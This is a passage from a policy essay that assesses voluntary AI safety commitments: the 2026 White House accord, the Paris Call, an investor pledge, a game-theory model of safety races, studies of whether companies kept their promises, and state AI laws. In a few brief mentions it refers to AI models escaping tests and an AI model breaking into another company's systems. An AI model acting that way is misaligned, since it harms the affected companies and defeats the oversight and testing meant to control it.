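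Large companies did help to stop or soften binding measures, but they did it by talking to the president, weeks or months before the accord existed. Direct lobbying was enough, as it was in Bill Gurley's story about city wi-fi. The voluntary promise then filled the gap that the lobbying had helped to create.

It's also doubtful that the accord had much legislation left to displace by late September. Duball described it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continued to oppose while Congress remained at an impasse, and opponents blocked an AI bill from Senator Mark Warner on the day of the signing. The accord may still give a president who doesn't want a law something to point to when people ask for one. Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive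 order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president spoke that day of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Statements by officials who already opposed regulation are much weaker evidence of displacement than a legislator dropping a bill and giving the accord as the reason would be.

AI Now's theory about narrow rules fits these events moderately well. In May, with a receptive president and no great public alarm, Musk and Zuckerberg resisted even a mild order. By the end of September, after the hacking incidents, both were willing to sign up to audits. The theory predicts this shift, although the incidents could also have changed their minds about the risks. OpenAI is a less clear case because, according to Semafor, it supported the order in May. It may have wanted a light rule to forestall a heavier one, or it may have thought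 the order was a good idea.

The 2023 White House commitments show that voluntary commitments need not replace regulation. The Biden administration announced them in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, alongside plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. It later issued the order, but the legislation never passed. Trump used similar commitments as an alternative to regulation. The difference lies mostly in what each government wanted to do next. A government that wants to avoid passing a law can find other excuses if it has no voluntary commitments to point to.

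The signatories answer that they never meant the accord to be final. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". Amodei also called it only "a start", and said that ways to address AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Some outside observers accept the accord roughly as a first step. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it a positive step in many ways, while *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (Atlantic Council, 2026) argues that it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

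The companies' statement about codifying is a weak reply to the displacement argument. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulation replaced them, on the assumption that regulation was coming. In 2026 the companies said only that codifying might make sense one day, and the steps they had in mind were their own four layers. A law that copied those layers would add a penalty for skipping an audit, but the auditor would still be checking whether the controls worked as the company intended. Critics who object to the choice of standard would get enforcement, but the law would adopt the standard they object to.

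Zuckerberg's "start" is also hard to reconcile with his call to Trump six weeks earlier. He may favour some future law and dislike only the regulator proposed at the time, but critics have grounds to ask which law he would support. Amodei is in a stronger position because, before he signed, he was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security took a similar approach internationally six weeks after the White House accord. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

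The main complaint is in the title of The Next Web's report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories set no deadlines and agreed no common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" could also let a developer decide that outside testing is not appropriate for its own model. "Operating as intended" in the American text has the same weakness.

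The Paris Call's lack of penalties matters less in France than in Washington, however. The European Union's AI Act already places legal duties on developers of the most capable models. The Paris Call does not replace those duties, so a French official who signed it did not give up any law in exchange. The shared alerts could be useful even without a penalty, because a developer that learns how a rival's model escaped a test can check its own models for the same fault. But Google and Meta, two of the largest developers, are outside the agreement and have not promised under it to send such alerts.

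## The view that voluntary commitments prepare the way for binding rules

A defender of voluntary commitments can admit that nobody enforces them and still think they are worth having if enforceable rules come later. The Commerce Department took roughly this position on the investor pledge. The senior official who told Axios that such commitments could be "a bridge to regulation" also called them a "necessary and impactful step" in developing standards for responsible AI. If that is right, the pledge lacks penalties because it is an early step, and it should be judged by what follows it.

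### What the organisers wanted from Washington

Two weeks before the launch, much of Silicon Valley had denounced President Biden's executive order. At the launch, Hemant Taneja argued that the order so far amounted mostly to reporting requirements, and that cooperation could keep it from growing into something worse. He also wanted investors to hold themselves accountable for the companies they fund.

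He separated this from regulation. At a Washington Post event that MeriTalk covered, he said his concern was "much more about governance, self-regulation, and re-establishing trust". He expected rules to come, though not too quickly, and wanted them to apply more to the uses of AI than to the underlying models. Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder had rejected the pledge outright, now asks for much the same approach to regulation.

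The Commerce official wanted commitments to lead to regulation, while Taneja hoped that cooperation would delay regulation and make it lighter. On 6 December 2023, three weeks after the launch, Teresa Carlson of Taneja's firm, General Catalyst, gave a statement to a Senate forum on AI and national security. Carlson (2023) asked for public money to lower the cost of computing power, and for "pro-innovation and uniform" rules among allied countries. She added that the firm did not make these requests "without offering our own commitments", and cited the pledge. She didn't ask for a law based on RIL's protocol. Her statement should have reassured founders who feared that the pledge would bring in regulation, but it offers little to anyone who hoped that it would.

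Taneja's distinction between governance and regulation also has a limit. An article in Fortune (2026) calls the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI serious efforts, but points out that each company sets its own thresholds, and that a company that slows down while its rival does not "has simply lost ground". The objection is strong where companies are racing to build the most powerful models. It matters less for most of the startups RIL was addressing. A company that uses someone else's model to write video scripts, for example, can test its product without giving a rival a dangerous lead.

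### How voluntary standards have hardened before

Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, gives the best historical support for the argument that voluntary commitments prepare the way for binding rules. In the title, "soft law" means voluntary frameworks and codes, and "hard law" means rules that can be enforced through courts or penalties.

Liu's example of success is in cybersecurity. A 2013 executive order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write a framework for managing security risks. NIST published it the following year as voluntary guidance. In 2016 officials reorganised the yearly security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions, which needed no new law or staff. A year later another order gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying the framework, and those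 that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Government contractors had to apply it too. Ohio, Utah and several other states then gave companies with security programmes in line with such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, by contrast, never became law. The Obama administration published it in 2012 as a voluntary code with seven rights over personal data, and said it wanted Congress to make the principles law. In 2015 the administration drafted a bill that the Federal Trade Commission could have enforced. Industry called the bill a barrier to innovation, consumer groups complained that it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws, and no member of Congress would sponsor it.

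According to Liu, the difference arose because the government could bind its own agencies through their budgets and its contractors through their contracts, but had no similar power over companies in general. Even the cybersecurity framework remains voluntary for most private operators of critical infrastructure. The success is therefore narrower than it first looks, although AI companies want federal contracts, so the government could use those to bind them too. The executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit new models for federal review up to 30 days before release. Liu calls it "a good place to start, but [...] a poor place to stop".

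Two cases cannot show how often soft law becomes binding. But in the successful case, officials spent several years tying the framework to audits and money, and in the failed case the administration's good intentions were not enough. The investor pledge has a further disadvantage, because a private group wrote it and no agency has a duty to build on it.

A pledge might become binding without any such effort if courts start to rely on it. According to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, voluntary standards often become reference points for regulators and courts. BBB National Programs runs industry self-regulation schemes, so it has an interest in making this claim, but state data breach laws are an example of it.

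Some companies also invite the government to build on their promises. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, lists the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" for a national law. This is better evidence that voluntary commitments can lead to binding rules than anything the investors said, although such a law would keep the standards the companies chose for themselves.

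A more pragmatic defence holds that the alternative to a pledge is usually no rule at all. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) made this argument about California's SB 1047, a bill that originally proposed a state body to set and enforce standards for AI developers. CEPA judged that Republican opposition and industry lobbying would block a similar law in Congress, whereas self-regulation "could prove politically palatable". If so, a pledge displaces very little regulation. But the same opponents would also resist later attempts to make the pledge binding.

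### Qualified support for the 2026 accord

Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has defended the 2026 White House accord. He thinks it points towards a standard for self-regulation but leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. A libertarian can be content with self-regulation as the final arrangement, so he is not defending the accord as a step towards binding rules. But earlier in 2026 the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* publicised his argument that the White House's testing framework for new models, which was voluntary and unpublished, would not reassure anyone.

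The Atlantic Council asks for more, and thinks either binding enforcement or federal oversight could make the accord work. These remedies differ, because a private body could enforce a promise without a government agency if its members had signed a contract accepting its fines. Federal oversight would put officials above that body who could correct it if it went easy on its members.

The usual model for combining voluntary commitments with binding rules is FINRA. Opinions on copying it for AI vary with the writer's general view of regulation, but few are unconditional. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, written for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies as long as they do not replace public oversight. Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also urges caution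 and would limit new governance to clear market failures or cases where uncertainty about the rules holds back important development. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the success of such a regulator will depend on the details of its design.

### A model of the race

Most of these arguments rely on analogy. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing best, offers a more exact argument. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing to build a valuable AI system. A team's strategy can be to take safety precautions in every round of the race ("always safe") or never to take them ("always unsafe").

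A safe team pays c each round for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. The two teams divide the market's revenue, b, in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete W steps wins a prize, B, and teams that finish together split it. An unsafe team that wins has a probability r of causing a disaster, in which case it loses all its gains.

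The authors mostly use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. If the risk of disaster is 60%, so that r = 0.6, a team's average payoff per round is as follows:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is safe** | B/2W + b/2 − c = 51 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| **Team is unsafe** | (1 − r)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) = 60.96 | (1 − r)(sB/2W + b/2) = 30.8 |

Two safe teams earn 51 a round each, nearly all of it from their half of the prize. If one drops its precautions, it finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, which brings its earnings to 152.4 a round including revenue. It keeps this only 40% of the time, but the average is 60.96, still more than 51. If a team's rival is unsafe, the team loses the race and earns 0.6 by staying safe, compared with 30.8 if it skips precautions too. Each team therefore gains by skipping precautions whatever the other does, and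 both end up with 30.8.

This dilemma exists only at intermediate levels of risk. With these numbers, safety spreads without help when r is above about 0.78, because unsafe teams lose their winnings so often. When r is below about a third, two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones, and Han and colleagues count risk-taking as the better outcome for the group. A regulator can rarely tell early on which case it faces, because the dangers of a new technology become clear only after people have started using it.

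### Punishing everyone, or only those who break their word

Suppose a regulator punishes every unsafe team by slowing it from speed 1.5 to 0.5. When the risk is 60% (r = 0.6), this works well. Skipping precautions no longer gives a team an advantage, so both teams play safe and earn 51 each instead of 30.8. But if the risk is really only 10%, the same sanction leaves both teams worse off, which the paper calls over-regulation. Without the regulator, two unsafe teams would earn 69.3 each. The sanction would cut that to 24.3, so they would switch to safety and earn 51 each, 18.3 less than without the regulator.

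Their alternative is a pledge that each team may make before the race, promising to play safe in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team promises and then skips precautions, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down as punishment. A partner that does this loses some of its own speed. For the outside institution, the paper suggests the European Union or the United Nations. A team that never promised can take risks without punishment.

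Pledging protects the teams that do it, because a pledger that meets a refuser plays unsafe too. When the risk is 60%, two pledgers earn 51 each, while a pledger and a refuser earn 30.8 each. Apart from the small cost of pledging, a team that pledges never does worse than one that refuses, and it does better when it meets another pledger. When the risk is 10%, two refusers earn 69.3 each, more than the pledgers' 51, so refusing spreads instead. In both cases the regulator gets the better outcome for the group without having to know the risk.

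This depends on the sanction, however. Without it, a team at r = 0.6 can promise safety, break its word and earn 60.96 against an honest partner. Cutting the cheat's speed to 1.25 reduces this to about 50.9, just below what it would have earned by keeping its promise. In this example, a sanction has to slow a cheat by about a sixth to deter it.

Han and colleagues simulate populations of 100 teams that copy successful strategies and occasionally try new ones. Pledges backed by sanctions avoid over-regulation when risk is low and reduce unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, whether partners or an institution punish cheats. But some cheats survive when punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat.

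### What the model leaves out

In the model, a disaster wipes out the unsafe team's winnings and harms nobody else, and group welfare counts only the racing teams. This is a serious omission for a technology that could harm people outside the race. At a risk of 10%, the advantage of racing unsafely is 18.3 per team per round, so any larger expected harm to outsiders would make the blanket sanction the better policy after all. The case for punishing only pledge-breakers is strongest where the danger falls mainly on the developer and its willing customers. That description fits many startups better than a company whose model might help someone build a biological weapon.

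The teams also stick to one strategy for the whole race. A later study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), found the effect its title describes, then modelled teams that copy their rival's last move. This effect could be a problem for a sanction that slows the offender down, because a company that has just fallen behind may cut more corners to catch up. A fine, or a ban on releasing the unsafe model, might avoid the problem.

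More importantly, a bridge to regulation ends in a rule that binds everyone, including those who refused to promise anything, whereas in the model their freedom to refuse prevents over-regulation. An investor who rejected the pledge could therefore accept the paper's conclusion. The paper supports only part of the Commerce Department's position. It shows that a voluntary promise can change behaviour if somebody punishes those who break it, and a law could provide the punishment.

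### Who could punish a broken promise

The main American commitments and the Paris Call have no sanction of this kind. Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* urged the companies behind the 2023 White House commitments to set target dates and define their own enforcement mechanisms, but the accord three years later still had none.

The closest match is in Europe, where developers may sign a voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says that US companies have done so. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes the European Commission's power, since 2 August 2026, to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and ask for corrective measures. She warns that the Commission still relies partly on the companies' own definitions of what counts as safe. The duties also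 apply to developers who never signed the code, so Europe has a law with a voluntary code attached rather than a pledge that binds only its signatories. California's SB 53, the subject of Ziosi (2026), *Trust but Verify*, similarly put legal force behind the practice of publishing safety frameworks.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the current arrangements. Among them are the lack of statutory powers to access models, the lack of independent checks on safety claims, and the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system. A regulator would need model access and independent checks to detect a breach before it could impose a sanction.

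Reputation, which Han and colleagues suggest as a punishment, has the same difficulty. In their model, a partner learns of a breach after one round, but under the accord the public has no right to see the audits, and RIL publishes no reports on its signatories. Damage to a company's reputation can punish a failure that becomes public, such as an AI model breaking into another company's systems, but it does little to punish the skipped test that came before.

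They also suggest contracts, which would be stronger. An investor could make safety testing a condition of each round of funding, which would go further than the ethics clause in Radical Ventures' term sheets. A single venture firm rarely controls a company, but Axios noted that together they can hold a majority. But an investor who withholds money from its own startup damages its own investment. In the model, cheating survives in this situation, where punishment hurts the punisher about as much as the cheat.

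A large customer is better placed, because it can often buy from a competitor at little cost. The federal government could require suppliers of AI to keep the accord's promises and cancel the contracts of those that didn't, much as it did with the cybersecurity framework. It could also reward good conduct, as the state laws do that protect companies with sound security programmes from data breach suits. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), a related model of companies choosing between technologies, includes third-party rewards for keeping a commitment as well as penalties for breaking it.

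Pressure from shareholders may grow as the large developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. A listed company that falsely told shareholders it had an independent audit would risk a lawsuit, but a company with a weak audit could avoid that risk by describing it accurately. The class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident alleges a breach of California's law on computer access and fraud, which applies to companies whether or not they have made a pledge.

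The companies may create a sanction themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to reporting by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They modelled the authority on FINRA, but nobody has said what enforcement powers it would have. FINRA can end a broker's business by expelling it because federal law requires most brokers to belong. Without a similar law for AI, a developer expelled from the Standards Authority could keep selling its models.

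## Whether commitments are kept, and whether law follows them

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that made the 2023 commitments. Fifteen signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The White House had rarely specified what would count as keeping a promise, so the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise about societal risks, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

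The researchers accepted as evidence only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as research papers, product policies, blog posts and model cards. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vagueness of the promises, and that vagueness also makes it hard to show that a company has broken one.

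The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (both 66.7%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that followed in September averaged 44.6%.

| Commitment | Average score |
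|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of unreleased models' parameters | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues count Palantir as 0% in one place and 100% in another. The commitment in that row had the lowest score with either figure.

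### Silence and breach

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. This matters most for the security of model parameters, where eleven companies scored zero. A company could guard its models well without saying so, since describing the defences might help a thief. But at least one company satisfied each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose something without much danger.

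Silence is harder to excuse on two other commitments. A reward for reporting flaws attracts nobody unless the company advertises it, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment. The other commitment was to report publicly, so a company that published nothing about a model it covered failed to keep it. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for publishing safety evaluations.

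Some of the scores are probably too high. Eight companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking. Those marks were worth four indicators, or 13.3 percentage points, the same as Apple's total score. Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a constructive step even when its other actions worked against that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

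Full marks for watermarking don't mean that the watermarks work. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, warn of "symbolic compliance", where a company takes credit for announcing a watermark but doesn't let outsiders verify it. They ran a small test with five outputs each of text, audio, images and video. Detectors found the watermark in 9 of 10 unaltered text and audio samples, but in only 1 of 20 after ordinary changes such as paraphrasing the text or speeding up the audio. Image and video watermarks survived 19 of 20 changes.

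The 2023 commitments promised "robust" marking of audio and visual content but not text, so the relevant failures are in audio, where Meta's watermark survived one in ten changes. Meta had received full marks on the indicator for this commitment. The test was very small and used an open model as a stand-in for Meta's products. Even so, a company can apparently satisfy the indicator with a watermark that disappears when the playback speed changes.

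Even a perfect score would not show that the promise had changed anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories did better because they already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, listing what they did about each part of it. Anthropic keeps a web page of roughly this kind, but outsiders have had to ask most of the other companies what they did. A year after the first seven signatories signed, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä wrote to them for MIT Technology Review, and six replied. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, was still asking Amazon's press office the same question in December 2024.

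### Promises that companies can rewrite

Later promises were sometimes easier to check. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Some developers have given access since, but they can withdraw it at any time.

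At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating which capabilities would make a model too dangerous and what the company would do if a model reached them. Twenty companies eventually signed, but eight had not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The published frameworks have had some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out a model having crossed a threshold.

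Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. This is a hard test for a young field, and a company that matched the best company on each criterion would still score only 54%. The frameworks' vague wording is a bigger problem than their scores. Most companies write "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as pausing development, so an outsider often can't tell whether a company has kept its promises.

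A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes properly, and missed 30% altogether. They were also more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%). An AI system helped with the first round of coding and only Zhu checked it by hand, so the exact figures may be off. The 75% also seems to exclude new commitments, which could make up for some of the losses. But the direction is clear enough that regulators should read earlier versions of a framework as well as the latest.

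Anthropic, one of the White House signatories, revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, in May 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that outside observers thought the revision weakened several commitments, and that no outside body had the power to object or demand a justification. Rost rates voluntary commitments by AI developers as "failing" on four of six tests from political theory, including accountability. These ratings are one person's judgment, and Rost also credits the developers with building more safety infrastructure than any law required.

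Anthropic's record on disclosure is better than the case suggests. It has published a marked-up copy of every revision of this policy from version 2.2 onward. Zhu checked one of these copies, and it showed all five material changes in that revision. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. A list of known loosenings will therefore tend to count against developers that disclose their changes.

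### What became of the investor pledge

Nobody appears to have measured whether signatories of the investor pledge have kept it. No signatory seems to have announced a withdrawal either, though a firm that had lost interest would have had little reason to say so.

Responsible Innovation Labs' protocol has fallen short of what its organisers planned. In the summer of 2023 the organisation described it as an "accountability mechanism" for startups and investors. *A better way to build* (Adams), a later, undated account by the same organisation, names only one startup that has used the protocol's resources, Humanitas, which makes AI tools for non-profits.

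Lowenstein Sandler predicted in early 2024 that the commitments could "reshape the diligence landscape" for AI startups. The best evidence that they did comes from General Catalyst. In *Testimony of Mr. Marc Bhargava*, Bhargava (2025) told a House subcommittee that the firm had made checks for ethical and operational risks "a routine part of our due diligence process". He also wanted startups to adopt model cards, audits and red-teaming early, much as RIL's protocol recommends. But he never mentioned the pledge, which his colleague Teresa Carlson had cited to the Senate about eighteen months before. The testimony is also the firm's own account of its conduct, and General Catalyst, whose chief executive co-founded RIL, was always the signatory most likely to follow through.

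Recent surveys ask about responsible AI in general rather than the pledge. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the investor network Reframe Venture and two partner organisations surveyed 56 venture investors. They also interviewed 30 investors and fund backers (Fehlinger 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*). ImpactAlpha reported that most respondents thought responsible AI was good business, but only 14% (about eight people) rated their own firm's assessment of AI risks as "good", and 27% (about fifteen) thought they had enough expertise in-house.

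Reframe Venture had hoped for 100 answers. It distributed the survey through its own community and that of ImpactVC, another investor network, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025). People who join such networks probably care more about responsible investing than most venture capitalists do, so the survey may exaggerate how widely investors believe in responsible AI. The low figures for expertise are more convincing, because firms with less interest in the subject have probably done less about it.

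Investors complained more about not knowing what regulation would require, and when, than about the cost of complying with it. This is relevant to the argument that compliance costs hurt startups.

The institutions that fund venture firms, such as pension funds and endowments, are in a similar position. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) describes a survey in which 75% of respondents saw the harmful side effects of data and AI as a significant long-term investment risk. Only 19% thought they had enough expertise to develop their own approach, and 88% were interested in due diligence questions to put to venture firms. The sample seems to have been very small. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* mentions conversations with 26 institutions, but no whole number out of 26 comes to 75%, while 16 respondents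 would fit all three percentages.

These institutions could enforce something like the investor pledge by refusing money to venture firms that ignored it. But they currently rely on the venture firms' knowledge of AI and admit that they can't properly evaluate those firms. Few of the venture investors rate their own firm's knowledge of AI highly.

In December 2025 the organisers of the venture survey released a due diligence toolkit, which Fehlinger calls the first practical framework designed specifically for venture capital investment. RIL had published a protocol for startups and investors two years earlier. Whether the organisers had forgotten that protocol or didn't think it practical, Fehlinger's description suggests that the pledge had not become the industry's standard.

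### What the state laws require

Binding rules for the largest developers have come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a safety framework, as the companies at Seoul had promised to do voluntarily. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what a violation is. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

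New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

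Under California's SB 53, a company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine, which no voluntary commitment could impose. But the company still writes the framework. Violations of a vague framework are hard to prove, so the fine gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will". Rost adds that the law imposes reporting duties but gives the state no authority over whether a developer releases a model.

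The duty to justify changes also has a gap, because a justification explains why a framework changed, and Zhu argues that readers first need a list of what changed. Anthropic has gone further than the law requires by keeping an itemised list of changes to its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that closely follows the California law's wording. The list covers four versions, but the first three are no longer on the portal where Anthropic published them, so readers can't check the list against the texts.

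### Whether the pledges led to the laws

People who think voluntary commitments prepare the way for law can point to the order of events. Companies invented safety frameworks and promised at Seoul to publish them, and twelve did. California then made publication compulsory. Legislators had existing frameworks to draw on and could see that companies were able to produce them.

States may instead have legislated because the promises had fallen short. Eight of the Seoul signatories had published no framework, and the rest could weaken theirs without telling anyone. The laws add deadlines and fines that the promises lacked, but that alone doesn't show why legislators acted, since almost any law would have added them.

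Both explanations could be right, because voluntary practice may have given legislators their wording while its failures gave them a reason to act. One way to test them is to look at which promises became law. If legislators were building on success, they should have started with the promises companies kept best. Watermarking had the highest score in the White House study, and both California and the European Union have legislated on it. But the state laws also compel developers to report incidents, and sharing information with government was among the promises companies kept least. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they did it. Since both well-kept and poorly kept promises have become law, this test favours neither explanation.

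The companies made the 2023 commitments to the federal government, which has still not passed a law on the same issues, while states that received no such promises have. This fits the displacement argument, but it fits equally well with the explanation that Congress was never close to passing an AI law.

Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, two months before six companies promised President Trump that they would have external auditors. That promise may have been easier to make because some of the companies would soon need auditors anyway. Illinois also wasn't simply copying established practice, since seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero even for involving internal auditors.

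Better evidence would come from the legislative record. Sponsors who wanted to build on the pledges would tell colleagues that companies already publish frameworks, so the bill requires nothing impractical, while sponsors who thought the pledges had failed would list the companies that had promised a framework and never produced one. The companies' lobbying would also help, because a developer that saw its promise as a step towards law should support a bill that requires only what it already does. If it fights such a bill, that strengthens the argument that pledges displace law. If votes shifted after a publicised failure, such as a model escaping from a test, the incident may have mattered more than any promise.

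The investor pledge has little part in either explanation. None of the three laws appears to draw on RIL's protocol, and New York's revenue threshold excludes almost every startup, so these laws have not turned the pledge into binding rules for small companies.

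## How to tell regulatory capture from ordinary consultation

Officials writing a rule on testing AI models will want to talk to people who have built such models, and most of those people work for the companies the rule would bind. Officials consult industry before writing good rules as well as bad ones, so consultation alone does not prove capture, though critics on both sides see it as a sign.

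*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. A law that serves the public is therefore not capture, even if companies persuaded the legislature to pass it. Nor is a bad law that officials wrote on their own, even if the industry profits from it.

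This definition is broader than the idea Bill Gurley took from George Stigler, since it also covers companies that obtain weak rules or none. Both charges of capitulation therefore fit it and need the same two kinds of evidence.

### Outcomes that would count

Wei and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into three groups:

- The content of a policy. Rules may be too weak to protect the public, or so demanding that they shut out new companies. A product standard may suit one company's product, or a law may trade one public aim against another badly.
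- Its enforcement. Regulators may excuse particular companies, or pursue only some of those that break the rules.
- The institutions behind it. An agency may lack the money to enforce its rules, or have two missions and carry out only one. A poor federal policy may also override better state laws, which lawyers call preemption.

Capture is hard to tell from consultation because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the next most common goal, beneficial use of AI, came up in only seven. Innovation and competitiveness were also on the list, and Wei and colleagues do not try to settle the disagreement. Someone who puts innovation first may see a strict law as a sign of capture, while someone who puts preventing harm first may see a weak law that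 way.

### What seventeen interviews found

The interviews took place in January and February 2024. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, including four from Europe. None worked at the time for a company that developed general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in American AI policy.

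Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers talk about and how they see it, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, academic capture in 10, information management in nine, and status and media capture in seven each. The full list has 15 channels. Wei and colleagues set one aside, private threats, as less relevant to the United States. They give examples of the other 14:

| Channel | Example |
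|---|---|
| Advocacy | Companies meet officials privately and at dinners. Industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. |
| Procedural obstruction | Some companies may be deliberately slowing the bodies that write technical standards. |
| Donations and gifts | Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would give money to support like-minded candidates. |
| Revolving door | Cédric O, a former senior French official, helped to found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act. |
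| Agenda-setting | Companies tell policymakers that regulation would cost the United States an "AI arms race" with China. |
| Information management | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. |
| Information overload | Many companies sent comments to NIST on its framework for managing AI risks. |
| Group identity | Lobbyists appeal to party loyalty or, in Europe, to national interest. |
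| Relationship networks | One executive's many personal connections give a major AI company more say. |
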